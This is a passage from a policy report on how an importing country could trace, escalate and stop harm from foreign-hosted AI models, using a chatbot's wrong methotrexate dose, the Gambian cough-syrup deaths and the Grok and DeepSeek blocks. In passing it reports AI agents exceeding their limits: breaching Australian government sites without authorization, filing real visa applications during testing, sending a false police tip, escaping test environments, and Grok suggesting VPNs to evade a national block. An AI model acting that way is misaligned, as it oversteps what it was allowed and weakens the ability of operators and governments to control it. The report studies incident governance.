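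Developers have published little about how they would trace harm through other companies' products. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety frameworks of eleven companies and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly mention this kind of tracing. The companies may do more internally than they publish.

The main objection is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and a long-lived store of those conversations would attract thieves and police forces. Patients might also stop asking questions they need answered. Sidhu and colleagues accept that protecting privacy by collecting less data about users can make an incident harder to trace.

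The conflict is limited because identifying the model does not require the conversation. The request number, time, model version and settings are enough, and they reveal almost nothing about a patient, particularly if the developer stores them apart from the customer's account. Developers could keep these records for years and delete the text after 30 days. Judging whether the model caused the harm requires the text, but only for the few conversations that somebody reports. The contact point could ask the developer to keep the text for one request number, and the developer would delete the rest on schedule. Even the text of the nurse's question about the usual dose of methotrexate probably did not mention the patient.

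This reply does not cover harms that take longer to develop than the text is kept, such as a gradual dependence on a chatbot, so users would have to save those conversations themselves. The reply also depends on somebody sending the request in time. A local representative could receive the request if the law provides for one. In the clinic's country, the company in the capital is better placed to pass it on, because it is already the developer's customer and can look up the request number.

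## Getting a case to someone who can act

The contact point cannot correct the model that gave the methotrexate answer, even if it has identified that model. *Escalation* means passing a case to a body with more information or more power to act. It requires deciding whether the case is serious enough and where to send it. These decisions need to be made separately because there may be nobody to receive a serious case.

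### Whether the case is grave enough

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) offer eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident calls for international coordination. They drew 27 candidates from AI law, incident databases and older fields such as nuclear safety and public health, then kept those that bear on the decision, have a precedent elsewhere, and require only information that officials could realistically have. Officials apply the criteria in order and reach one of three results: "escalate" if countries need to act together, "alert" if others should get a warning or help, or "discard" if no international response is needed.

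| Criterion | Rule | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Continue if AI was in the causal chain. If the evidence is weak, gather more in the meantime. | Yes, with medium confidence |
| 2. Scope | Continue unless an exclusion applies. The framework has none, even for military systems. | No exclusion |
| 3. Immediate danger | Escalate if a model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, if someone stole a dangerous model's weights and nobody has contained the theft, or if the developer cannot confirm that it can shut its system down. | No |
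| 4. Pattern | If a recent incident had the same root cause, add the harms together. | Unknown |
| 5. Severity | Escalate if harm of a recognised kind reaches level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic"). | Level 3, if the patient recovers |
| 6. Spread | Escalate if harm has occurred in two countries, or if it is still spreading across borders and only action abroad can contain it. | Escalate |
| 7. Permanent harm | Escalate if irreversible damage in one country has consequences for others. | Not reached |
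| 8. Near miss | Alert if severe harm almost happened and the same failure could affect other systems. | Not reached |

The clinic's country cannot answer the fourth question alone. Incidents that share a technical cause, such as the same model, count as recent if they occur within about 30 days. The window is 90 days when different models behave in the same harmful way, because that takes longer to notice. Gomez and colleagues think only a central body with data from several companies could check for patterns across different models.

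A patient who recovers after two weeks in hospital probably counts as severity level 3, a "significant impact requiring intervention". If the patient died, the case would reach at least level 4, which alone would trigger escalation under the rule. This threshold seems too low for medication errors, because a country would have to call for international coordination over every death in which a chatbot played a part, and other countries would soon stop reading its messages.

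The recovered patient's case goes on to the sixth criterion. The contact point knows of harm in only one country, but if replays show that the model still gives the wrong dose, the result is "escalate", because apps in other countries use the same model and only its developer, who is abroad, can correct it. If replays instead trace the wrong dose to the app's own instructions, the company in the capital can fix them, so the result is "discard" and the case is left to the national authorities. An importing country would have to escalate almost any continuing fault in a hosted model, however modest, because only the developer abroad could fix it. It would therefore need its own threshold for escalating, such as passing on only faults that testers have reproduced and that could kill.

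Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents, and varied the details to see when the result would change. Five incidents came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The exercise exposed three weaknesses in rules that leave escalation to developers:

- Rules that wait for confirmed harm act too late when somebody steals a model's weights, because the developer can see the theft but not what the thief does next.
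- Rules that assess incidents one at a time miss harms that build up. OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but no single event would have triggered a report.
- Rules written in legal language, such as the EU's "infringement of obligations" protecting fundamental rights, are hard to apply in a hurry.

Gomez and colleagues classed the Tumbler Ridge shooting as "discard" because they judged that ChatGPT could have helped to detect the attacker but did not help to cause the attack. A later report that the chatbot had discussed classroom violence with her could change that result, so the classification depends heavily on what officials know at the time. The test covered only ten incidents, which cannot represent every kind of harm, and the team that wrote the criteria also applied them. They accept that other assessors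 might judge some cases differently. For example, they discarded a case of military targeting as out of scope, although their framework excludes no domain.

### Where to send it

The contact point has four possible addresses.

| Address | What it can do | Why it might not answer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Search its logs, test old versions and correct the model for every country | The message goes to customer support, an admission invites lawsuits, or the country brings in too little money |
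| The home regulator | Order the developer to hand over documents or change the model | It answers to its own public, may want to protect an export industry, and may be short of staff |
| Other importing countries | Search their own reports, repeat the test, warn their users and write to the developer jointly | They have no contact point, or cannot share their reports |
| An international body | Compare reports, confirm the fault and warn everyone at once | None has this task for AI |

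The case should normally go to the developer first, but it makes sense to send it to at least one other importing country on the same day. That way, a second authority will have seen the fault for itself if the developer quietly changes the model.

Even a willing recipient can miss a message sent to the wrong inbox, as happened with OpenAI's email to Australia about the Medicare break-in. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the break-in took place on 19 June and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. Its email reached the public inbox at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare found the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email.

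OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that officials heard almost three months after the event. But Australia, a rich country with a security centre that works around the clock, then lost another nine days because the message had no obvious destination. In public health, every country names an office that WHO can reach at any hour. A published list of such offices for AI, covering both governments and developers, would cost very little. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offers to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents, and the list would be an easy place to start.

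### The cough syrups in The Gambia

In 2022 The Gambia, a small West African country that imports its medicines, had to take a poisoning case to all four kinds of address. The poison was diethylene glycol, an ingredient of antifreeze and brake fluid that destroys the kidneys. Manufacturers sometimes use it in place of more expensive solvents. It killed 107 people in the United States in 1937 and has caused at least 15 major outbreaks of poisoning since, according to *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children*.

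On 21 June a consignment of children's syrups arrived in The Gambia from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, a company in the Indian state of Haryana. Over the next five weeks, a kidney specialist at the country's only teaching hospital saw an unusual number of small children who had stopped passing urine, and told the health ministry on 26 July. *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023) explains that nobody routinely counted such cases, so there was no normal rate to compare them with. The warning therefore depended on one doctor's judgement that something was wrong. By 12 August, 30 of the 37 known patients had died.

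| Date in 2022 | Event | Days since the specialist's warning |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July | The specialist alerts the health ministry | 0 |
| 23 August | The ministry asks the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for help | 28 |
| 7 September | The ministry tells the public to stop using paracetamol syrups | 43 |
| 16 September | It adds promethazine syrups, and the CDC team arrives | 52 |
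| 29 September | WHO writes to India about suspected contamination | 65 |
| 4 October | The Gambia suspends all imports from Maiden | 70 |
| 5 October | WHO alerts the world | 71 |

It took much of this time to find the cause. Early laboratory tests, which experts in Senegal and Ghana helped analyse, detected two sets of bacteria, according to court testimony in The Point. There had been floods, so it was reasonable to suspect infection from dirty water. The doctors treating the children then noticed that parents had given them syrups for fever and vomiting. When investigators interviewed families, the carers of only 14 of 26 children could name the maker of at least one medicine. Eight of the 14 named the same company.

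The Gambia had no laboratory that could test medicines for the poison. The ministry and WHO had 23 samples analysed, and laboratories in Ghana and Switzerland found diethylene glycol and a related poison, ethylene glycol, in four of Maiden's products. WHO had first heard about the products in September and issued its alert within five weeks. Health workers, with help from UNICEF and the Red Cross, then went house to house collecting the syrups. By the day of the alert, The Gambia had recorded 82 cases and 66 deaths.

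WHO (2022) noted in its alert that the manufacturer had given no guarantees of the products' safety and quality. India halted production at Maiden's factory that October, according to SABC News. It also sent control samples of the four products to a government laboratory in Chandigarh, which found neither poison, South First reports. India's drugs controller, V. G. Somani, sent WHO these results in a letter on 13 December. He complained that WHO had drawn a "premature deduction" on 29 September and had repeated it since without waiting for independent verification, according to The Tribune. He also objected that every message from WHO had hinted that the syrups were the main cause of death, Medical Dialogues reports.

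India's tests did not settle the matter, because a clean sample in India does not show that a bottle bought in Banjul was safe. Stronger evidence on the cause came almost three years after the deaths, in *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025). The study compared 63 sick children with 258 healthy ones from the same villages. Of the sick children, 59 percent had taken one of the four suspected syrups, against 6 percent of the others. The adjusted odds ratio of 1.76 is surprisingly small given those figures, but it also links the syrups to the illness. WHO and the Gambian ministry ran the study, and both had a stake in the dispute. Still, their result agrees with the chemical evidence, and it is hard to think of another explanation for both.

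The Standard reports that in 2023 the parents of 20 children sued Maiden in The Gambia, along with the local distributor Atlantic Pharmaceuticals, the medicines regulator and the health ministry, and asked for about $250,000 per child. The Gambia Journal reports that the judge had Maiden served through a newspaper. A court may have to do this when a company has no legal presence in the country. In October 2024 the judge ruled that the families could sue the state, and said it had failed in its responsibility to prevent the deaths (Dem, 2024, *Court rules that gov't is liable to be sued in AKI case*). The case later involved more than 190 families, and the judge was setting dates for the final written arguments (Sambou, *Judge Sets Tight Deadlines for Final Briefs in AKI Children's Death Lawsuit*). Even if they win, the families will find it harder to collect from a factory in Haryana than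 from the distributor and the state.

### Acting on another country's findings

WHO's alert was most useful to countries that had found nothing themselves, because their authorities could start from the names it listed and did not have to discover the poison again. Under *reliance*, a regulator gives weight to another authority's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. Five days after the alert, South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA (2022), warned the public about the four syrups. It had not registered any of them, but it thought they might have reached other countries. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, had not authorised them either, and told anyone who had bought them in The Gambia not to use them. The COMESA Competition Commission's *Substandard /Contaminated Paediatric Medicines by Maiden Pharmaceuticals Limited (Haryana, India)* also drew on the alert, for a trade bloc of eastern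 and southern African states.

A list of named products protects people only from those products. In December 2022, two months after the alert, syrups from another Indian company killed children in Uzbekistan. When the trial opened, Michigan Public (2023) reported that the Uzbek government put the toll at 65 and accused the company, Marion Biotech, of paying officials $33,000 to skip compulsory testing. WHO had to keep issuing new alerts. A later one, reproduced in Malta Medicines Authority's *Substandard (contaminated) Syrup Medicines*, refers to four earlier warnings about contaminated liquid medicines in 2022 and 2023.

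Nepal sent its own inspectors to the Indian factories of companies that wanted to export to Nepal, and blacklisted 16 that failed. Such inspections are expensive for a poor country, but they can find a bad factory before its products arrive. Nepal could insist on them because the companies needed its permission to sell there.

In June 2023, India began requiring government laboratories to test cough syrups before export. In the autumn of 2025, more than 20 children died in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh after taking Coldrif, a syrup made in Tamil Nadu. A state laboratory found that a sample was nearly half diethylene glycol. The usual limit is about 0.1 percent. This time India's own regulator reported the contamination to WHO, on 8 October, and WHO issued an alert five days later. The regulator also said nobody had exported the syrup.

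India's regulator had therefore become a much better source of information, at least when the victims were Indian. But the export testing rule did not cover syrups sold within India, so it had not protected Indian children. WHO expressed concern about that gap. As in The Gambia, the problem was discovered only after children were in hospital. Importing countries still had to rely on India's assurance that the syrup had not been exported. We cannot tell from these cases whether India would now accept a foreign finding against one of its exporters more readily than it did in 2022.

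### Who would receive a case about AI

The EU's AI Office is probably the most promising foreign regulator for the clinic's country to approach. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a general-purpose model, order corrections and have the model taken off the EU market. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (2026) ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of real enforcement") describes three ways to bring it a case. Any person or company can complain about a suspected breach, companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and people who work with a provider can use a confidential whistleblower tool. Read literally, "any person" includes a nurse outside Europe, but the complaint would have to allege a breach of the AI Act, and one wrong dose is not obviously a breach.

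The office also has few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An importing country that wrote instead to a national authority in the EU might struggle to find the right one. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point. The AI Office can act on its own information, but that information sometimes arrives late. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

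Most of the leading developers are American, so the United States matters more as a home regulator. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice version failed to load. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices the next day.

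Under the arrangements Hoefer describes, the companies are to inform federal officials, and the voluntary channels lead to the three American agencies. Hoefer describes no channel that sends reports to a foreign government. It is also unclear whether the White House's demand is legally binding because, according to Fischer and Presta, no federal law clearly required such reports even at the end of November.

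The American guidance would not cover the methotrexate case in any event. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's controls. The visa applications seem to fit that definition, but a model that answers a nurse's question wrongly has stayed within its task. The guidance would help an importing country more if an agent targeted the country's own computer systems, because companies that follow the guidance will preserve logs and reconstruct what their agents did. Somebody would still have to tell the country about the incident, and that could take months. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company detected it in late September and informed the police in early October. A foreign clinic is unlikely to be notified faster than an American police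 force was.

Several governments have AI safety or security institutes that belong to a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kenya was the only African country among the network's ten founding members. The institutes have the technical skill to confirm a fault, but governments set them up to test and advise and gave them no enforcement power. One of them could still be a good place for a small country to send a case if it needs an expert to repeat a test.

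The OECD's news-based incident monitor neither receives cases from national authorities nor investigates them. The OECD has also written a common reporting framework, which would at least let two countries describe the same incident using the same fields.

These gaps were a subject of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law that met in London in December 2025. In a closed session, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed how to prevent and respond to serious incidents. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, participants thought many organisations had never tested their response plans in a realistic exercise. They also thought the institutes understand the models but cannot give orders, while the regulators who have that power often lack the expertise. Giving the institutes enforcement powers might make things worse, because companies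 voluntarily let them test unreleased models and might stop.

Most participants wanted common international rules for handling incidents. Others replied that countries differ too much in their capacity, politics and tolerance of risk. The session recommended systems that can exchange information without being identical, secure channels for cases that affect several countries, and money to help poorer countries take part. These ideas had support among participants but were not agreed positions, and the session did not establish who would pay.

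Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 may offer another route. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The proposed subjects include the disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 includes the main exporting states, so it could agree to measures that importing countries cannot achieve by themselves. But most importing countries are not members, and a promise to disclose incidents to fellow members would not help the clinic's country. Those countries have a year to ask for a clause that covers any country where the harm occurs.

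### Whether AI needs an alert system like WHO's

The argument for an international body that pools countries' reports is that a fault in a hosted model can reach every country that uses it on the same day, while a contaminated batch of medicine reaches only some countries. The evidence is also scattered across countries, and a body that pooled it could spot a pattern and tell all of them.

Recipients could also check an AI alert much more easily than The Gambia could check its syrups. If the alert gave the exact question, a pharmacist in another country could ask local apps the same question a few hundred times that afternoon. Relying on the alert would then require less trust, because each regulator could confirm the finding itself.

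South Africa could check WHO's list against its register of medicines, but no country has a comparable register of AI products. If an alert named a model, most regulators would not know whether any app in their country used it. An alert system would therefore work much better after countries had required companies to disclose which base models their products use.

The need for secrecy is a serious objection to publishing some kinds of incident. A public warning that a certain phrasing makes a model explain how to attack a power grid would help attackers until the developer fixed it. In such cases, the body could warn governments in confidence and publish after the repair, as computer security researchers often do. Hoefer also raises companies' fear of lawsuits as a reason for secrecy. Neither concern applies much to the methotrexate error. Learning that a chatbot gets a dose wrong doesn't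 help anyone carry out an attack, and the evidence comes from a clinic and a series of replays, so the body could publish it without the company's files.

Rivalry between exporting states may be harder to overcome. India's dispute with WHO concerned one medium-sized company. The largest AI developers are among the most valuable companies in the world, and the American and Chinese governments each treat the success of their own developers as a national interest. Each would probably welcome alerts about the other's models and contest those about its own. WHO could publish over India's objections because it did not need India's consent and had laboratory results from outside the country. An AI body would need the same independence, so it could not be part of the American or Chinese government.

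A developer that learned of a coming alert could correct the model, rerun the question on its own servers and truthfully report that it found no fault. The body issuing the alert should therefore ask authorities in two countries to repeat the test and keep dated records before it contacts the company. This takes a day or two, which is a reasonable delay unless patients are in immediate danger.

The third objection is that there is no agreement on what would justify an alert. WHO could compare the syrups with a numerical limit for diethylene glycol, but there is no accepted limit for wrong medical answers. A model that gives one wrong answer in a thousand may still be more reliable than a tired nurse working from memory. Gomez and colleagues' criteria are a useful draft, but they would escalate too many of an importing country's cases and have been tested only in a small trial.

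An alert could, however, leave each country to decide whether a model is acceptable and what to do about it. It could state, for example, that a certain question, in a certain language, produced a dangerous answer in 12 of 300 attempts on a given date. That would avoid most of the argument about thresholds. The body would still need a rule for what to send, but to begin with it would be enough to send alerts only about errors that could kill someone and that two countries have reproduced.

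The Gambian timeline suggests such a body should not come first. WHO's alert was one of the faster steps in 2022. Recognising the harm, finding the product and getting samples to a laboratory took most of the 71 days. An alert system for AI will have very little to send if no hospital asks whether a chatbot was involved. A few importing countries that already have contact points could start by emailing each other about confirmed faults, since none of them needs a developer's permission to check a fault by putting the same question to the model.

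## Stopping a foreign model

If the developer accepts that its model gives the wrong methotrexate dose, it can correct the model, which removes most of the danger. If the developer disputes the finding or doesn't reply, the clinic's country has to decide whether to stop people from using the model, and how to do so without the developer's help.

### What stopping a model can mean

*Correction* changes a product so that it no longer does the harm. *Suspension* halts its use until the company meets set conditions. *Withdrawal* ends or restricts its availability in a country, and *recall* also reaches the copies people already have. *Blocking* prevents people from reaching the product, and a state can do it without the company's agreement.

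| Measure | Medicine | Model on a server abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The maker changes the formula or the leaflet | The developer retrains the model or adds a filter, or the app's provider rewrites its instructions |
| Suspension | Pharmacies stop selling it for now | The developer or the provider stops answering users in the country for now |
| Withdrawal | The product leaves the market | The developer refuses requests from the country, or retires the model everywhere |
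| Recall | Pharmacies and patients return what they have | There is nothing to return, but the developer can disable the model |
| Blocking | Customs officers stop shipments | Internet providers stop traffic to the service |

The EU's AI Act defines withdrawing an AI system as keeping it from reaching the market, and recalling one as getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. For a hosted model the two hardly differ, because switching off the server ends both new and existing use. The difference matters when a developer has published the weights, because it can stop offering the file but cannot recall a copy that a hospital, for example, runs on its own machine.

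The quickest remedy for a hosted model is for the developer to correct it, but the importing country cannot inspect the change, and the developer can undo it just as quickly. A filter that catches one nurse's wording of a question may miss a colleague's. The contact point therefore has to keep testing the model with several wordings of the question long after the developer reports a fix.

Correcting the model does not correct the answers it has already given. If thirty clinics copied "once a day" onto treatment cards, their patients will go on taking methotrexate daily. Somebody has to find and replace those cards, as in a medicine recall, starting from the app company's logs.

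### Recalling a medicine made abroad

Regulators grade recalls by how dangerous the product is. In the United States, the FDA uses Class I for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III covers products that are unlikely to hurt anyone. In Britain, a Class 1 recall starts at once, Class 2 within 48 hours and Class 3 within five days, while Class 4 is only a warning to take care. South Africa has a separate grade for how widely a recall must reach, and the widest type extends to the public through the media. Taking methotrexate daily can kill, so the treatment cards would need the most urgent class and a search that reaches individual patients.

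The company that holds the licence normally carries out the recall, because it knows which wholesalers bought the batch. If the maker is abroad, its local agent or the importer instead contacts customers, takes back the stock and reports how much was returned. The regulator can also ban further imports, and it can warn the public, which matters most when nobody knows where the product went.

The Gambia used all of these measures against the contaminated syrups in 2022 but did not recover every bottle. In October its police reported that the authorities had secured 41,462 of 50,000 bottles, which left 8,538, about one in six, unaccounted for.

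Withdrawing a medicine, rather than one bad batch of it, tends to be slow and to happen in only some countries. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, examined medicines that at least one country had withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of the adverse reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and the middle half of the products took between one and 15 years. Only 43 products (9 percent) were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 (39 percent) were withdrawn in just one country. Withdrawals were less common in Africa than on other continents.

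The six-year figure overstates how slow regulators were, because a first report proves little and its importance is clear only in hindsight. Some of the products may also never have been on sale in Africa. Even so, an importing country cannot assume that a withdrawal elsewhere will protect it. The same is true of AI if a model is withdrawn only in some countries. A developer that retires a model does so for everyone, but one that obeys an EU order need only switch the model off in the EU, and the clinic's app would keep working.

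### What the EU and Vietnam can order

On 11 September 2026, after a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"; Cornelißen, 2026) explains the steps that can lead to such measures. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the Commission demand documents and test a model. Article 93 lets it require the provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

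The Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue with the provider before using Article 93. The provider can offer commitments at that stage, and the Commission can make them binding. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, so stalling at the early steps is risky. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters. A developer with no assets in Europe could still ignore an order, as Clearview did, and the EU would then need another way to stop the model.

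The Commission does not appear to have withdrawn or recalled any model so far. It first used its new powers in August, to demand information about safety, security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("The EU asks AI developers to detail their safety practices"). Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received requests, and that most had not been talking to the AI Office informally. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. A model still in testing may not be on the EU market, in which case there would be nothing to withdraw.

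Vietnam's power is broader and less precise. Under Article 12(3) of its AI law, in the English text from VGP, the authorities can require the suspension, recall or reassessment of an AI system "when necessary". Article 12 covers incidents involving systems at every level of risk. Article 10(6) adds a power to suspend a system temporarily if an inspection finds that its provider classified it dishonestly. The law does not define "recall", so a company that receives a recall order may have to ask what it must do.

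Vietnam does not appear to have used either power since the law took effect in March 2026. If it did, the company behind a local app would probably have to obey, but a foreign developer could ignore the order.

### Levers inside the country

A government can also act on people and companies within its own borders. None of these levers reaches every user.

| Lever | Who acts | What it stops | What it misses |
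|---|---|---|---|
| Network block | Internet providers | Direct use of the service | Users with a VPN, and apps that call the model from a server abroad |
| App store removal | Apple and Google | New downloads | The website, and copies already on phones |
| Order to local companies | App providers, hospitals, banks | Local products and use at work | Staff using their own phones |
| Public procurement | Ministries and public hospitals | New government contracts | Private use |
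| Payment block | Banks and card companies | Subscriptions and paid interfaces | Free chatbots, and access through resellers |

When somebody types the name of a website, their internet provider normally looks up the numerical address of its server. In the simplest network block, the government tells providers to stop answering lookups for that name. Users can get round this by choosing another lookup service or by using a VPN, which routes their traffic through a different country. Blocking the numerical address is harder to avoid, but many services may share one address at a cloud company, and the block can cut off all of them.

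An order to a local company is much more precise. In the methotrexate case, the ministry could tell the company in the capital to stop its app from answering questions about doses, or to change models, and leave everything else running. The ministry would have to do this for each app that uses the model, so it first needs to know which apps use it.

Procurement works best if the government plans for stopping the model before it signs the contract. The contract can let a hospital suspend the service without penalty and oblige the supplier to keep another model ready. Payment blocks are useful against developers that charge for access. Since 2010, Norway has barred its banks from processing payments to unlicensed foreign gambling companies. A similar block might cut off the company in the capital, which pays the developer for each request, but it would not affect a pharmacist who uses the free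 chatbot.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, which xAI runs on the social network X. Users had been asking it to alter photographs so that real people, including children, appeared naked or nearly naked. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, describes the block as temporary and aimed at this "digital undressing". Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

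Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, had already sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January (The Vibes, 2026). X replied twice, but the regulator objected that the replies relied on users to report bad images and did not deal with risks in the tool's design, according to Marketing-Interactive.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Malaysia sends its first notice |
| 7 January | X replies |
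| 8 January | Malaysia sends another notice |
| 9 January | X replies again, and Grok limits image generation to paying users |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 21 January | X meets Malaysia's communications ministry and the MCMC |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block |
| 1 February | Indonesia announces that it is restoring access |

Limiting the feature to paying users did not satisfy either government. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) dates that change to the day before the Indonesian block. Malaysia's block lasted 12 days. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that X confirmed it had put the required safeguards in place, and that the regulator would continue to monitor the service. Indonesia's block lasted about three weeks and ended after X submitted a written commitment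 with specific steps, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). The News reports that an Indonesian official warned the ministry could suspend Grok again if it found violations. xAI also promised the Philippines a local version of Grok with no pornographic content.

People could get round the blocks from the start. *The Guardian* reported in January that Grok was still replying to accounts registered in Malaysia. One of its replies described the block as "pretty lightweight" and mentioned VPNs as a way round it. X remained open, and people could reach the chatbot there as well as on its own website. Such gaps are a serious weakness when blocking an image tool, because one person with a VPN can make a picture and send it to a whole school. They would matter less for the methotrexate error, since few nurses would get round a block to ask about a dose.

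The blocks were only part of the pressure on X to change Grok. Britain's regulator was investigating X, the EU opened its own investigation later that month, and in mid-January X announced worldwide limits on editing pictures of real people. The company might have made the same change without Indonesia's block. The blocks probably did speed up its dealings with the two governments, since Malaysia had received only inadequate letters before 11 January and had a meeting ten days later.

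Neither government is known to have tested Grok thoroughly before restoring access. Malaysia's announcement relied on X's explanations and "initial confirmation". In early February, Reuters reported that its journalists in the United States and Britain could still get Grok to produce sexualised images of people who had not consented. Users in Kuala Lumpur may have seen different results, but a regulator could have checked in an afternoon with a list of test requests.

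Trajano notes that Indonesia and Malaysia, like the Philippines, had experience of blocking pornography and gambling sites, and so already had the legal powers and the technical routine. They were therefore able to act quickly without an AI law. A country without that experience would have to find a legal basis and instruct its internet providers for the first time while the harm continued.

### DeepSeek in the German app stores

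Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, turned to Apple and Google in June 2025 after DeepSeek had not met her demands. She decided against fining DeepSeek because she could not have enforced the fine in China, according to The Edge Singapore. Apple and Google, by contrast, both have subsidiaries in Ireland.

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. Article 16 lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content, which the platform must review promptly. The commissioner said that data protection authorities in three other German states had coordinated with Berlin on the notice.

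Both companies refused to block the app, so Germans could still download DeepSeek from both stores at the end of 2025, about six months after the notice. The authority's annual report, Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit's *Jahresbericht 2025*, says the authority would next use the stores' internal complaint procedure under Article 20 of the same law. If that failed, it could turn to an out-of-court dispute body under Article 21.

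The notice failed partly because it was not an order. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether Apple and Google should judge complex disputes about data protection, and warns that an app could be illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another. This criticism is fair, because an app store can recognise a counterfeit product or a threat fairly easily but is badly placed to decide whether Chinese law protects a German user's chat history. If regulators want a store to remove an app, they should decide the legal question themselves and issue an order that the store can challenge in court.

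Government orders have worked elsewhere. When India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, TikTok disappeared from both Indian app stores within a day. India is a far larger market than the clinic's country, but the main difference from Berlin is that the Indian government made the decision itself instead of leaving it to the stores.

### What people lose when a product goes

Withdrawing a harmful medicine can also do harm. In July 2018, regulators in many countries recalled versions of valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, because an ingredient made in a Chinese factory contained a substance that probably causes cancer. *Population Impact of Generic Valsartan Recall* (Jackevicius, Krumholz and colleagues, 2020) followed about 55,000 patients in Ontario. In the month after the recall, the share who went to an emergency department with high blood pressure rose by about 55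 percent, from 0.11 to 0.17 percent. That was only roughly 30 extra visits, but the danger from the tablets was small too. The FDA estimated one additional cancer for every 8,000 people who took the highest dose for four years, and it told patients to keep taking their tablets until they had a replacement.

The damage is worse when one factory supplies much of the market. In late 2022, FDA inspectors found serious failings at an Indian plant that made about half of the US supply of cisplatin, a cancer drug. The company stopped production. In a survey of large American cancer centres the following spring, 70 percent were short of cisplatin and 93 percent were short of carboplatin, its usual substitute. In response, the FDA allowed imports of a Chinese version of cisplatin that it had not approved. A poor country in the same position would be much less likely to find a new supplier quickly.

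Some evidence about AI comes from Italy, where the data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. The company then made ChatGPT unavailable there for four weeks. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. In their first analysis, of about 8,000 people, the Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. The economists also found more interest in tools for evading the block. Their later analysis, of more than 36,000 people, had more mixed results. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less routine work. The first result therefore seems to overstate the effect. People also depended on chatbots much less in 2023 than they do now.

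Whether to withdraw a medical chatbot depends on what clinics would use instead. Suppose clinics ask it about methotrexate 20,000 times a year and it is wrong 1 percent of the time, giving 200 wrong answers. If nurses working from memory would be wrong 2 percent of the time, withdrawing the chatbot would double the errors to 400. If every clinic had a printed dosing chart that reduced the error rate to 0.2 percent, withdrawal would prevent 160 errors a year. The chart is cheap, and the ministry should send it to clinics before withdrawing the chatbot.

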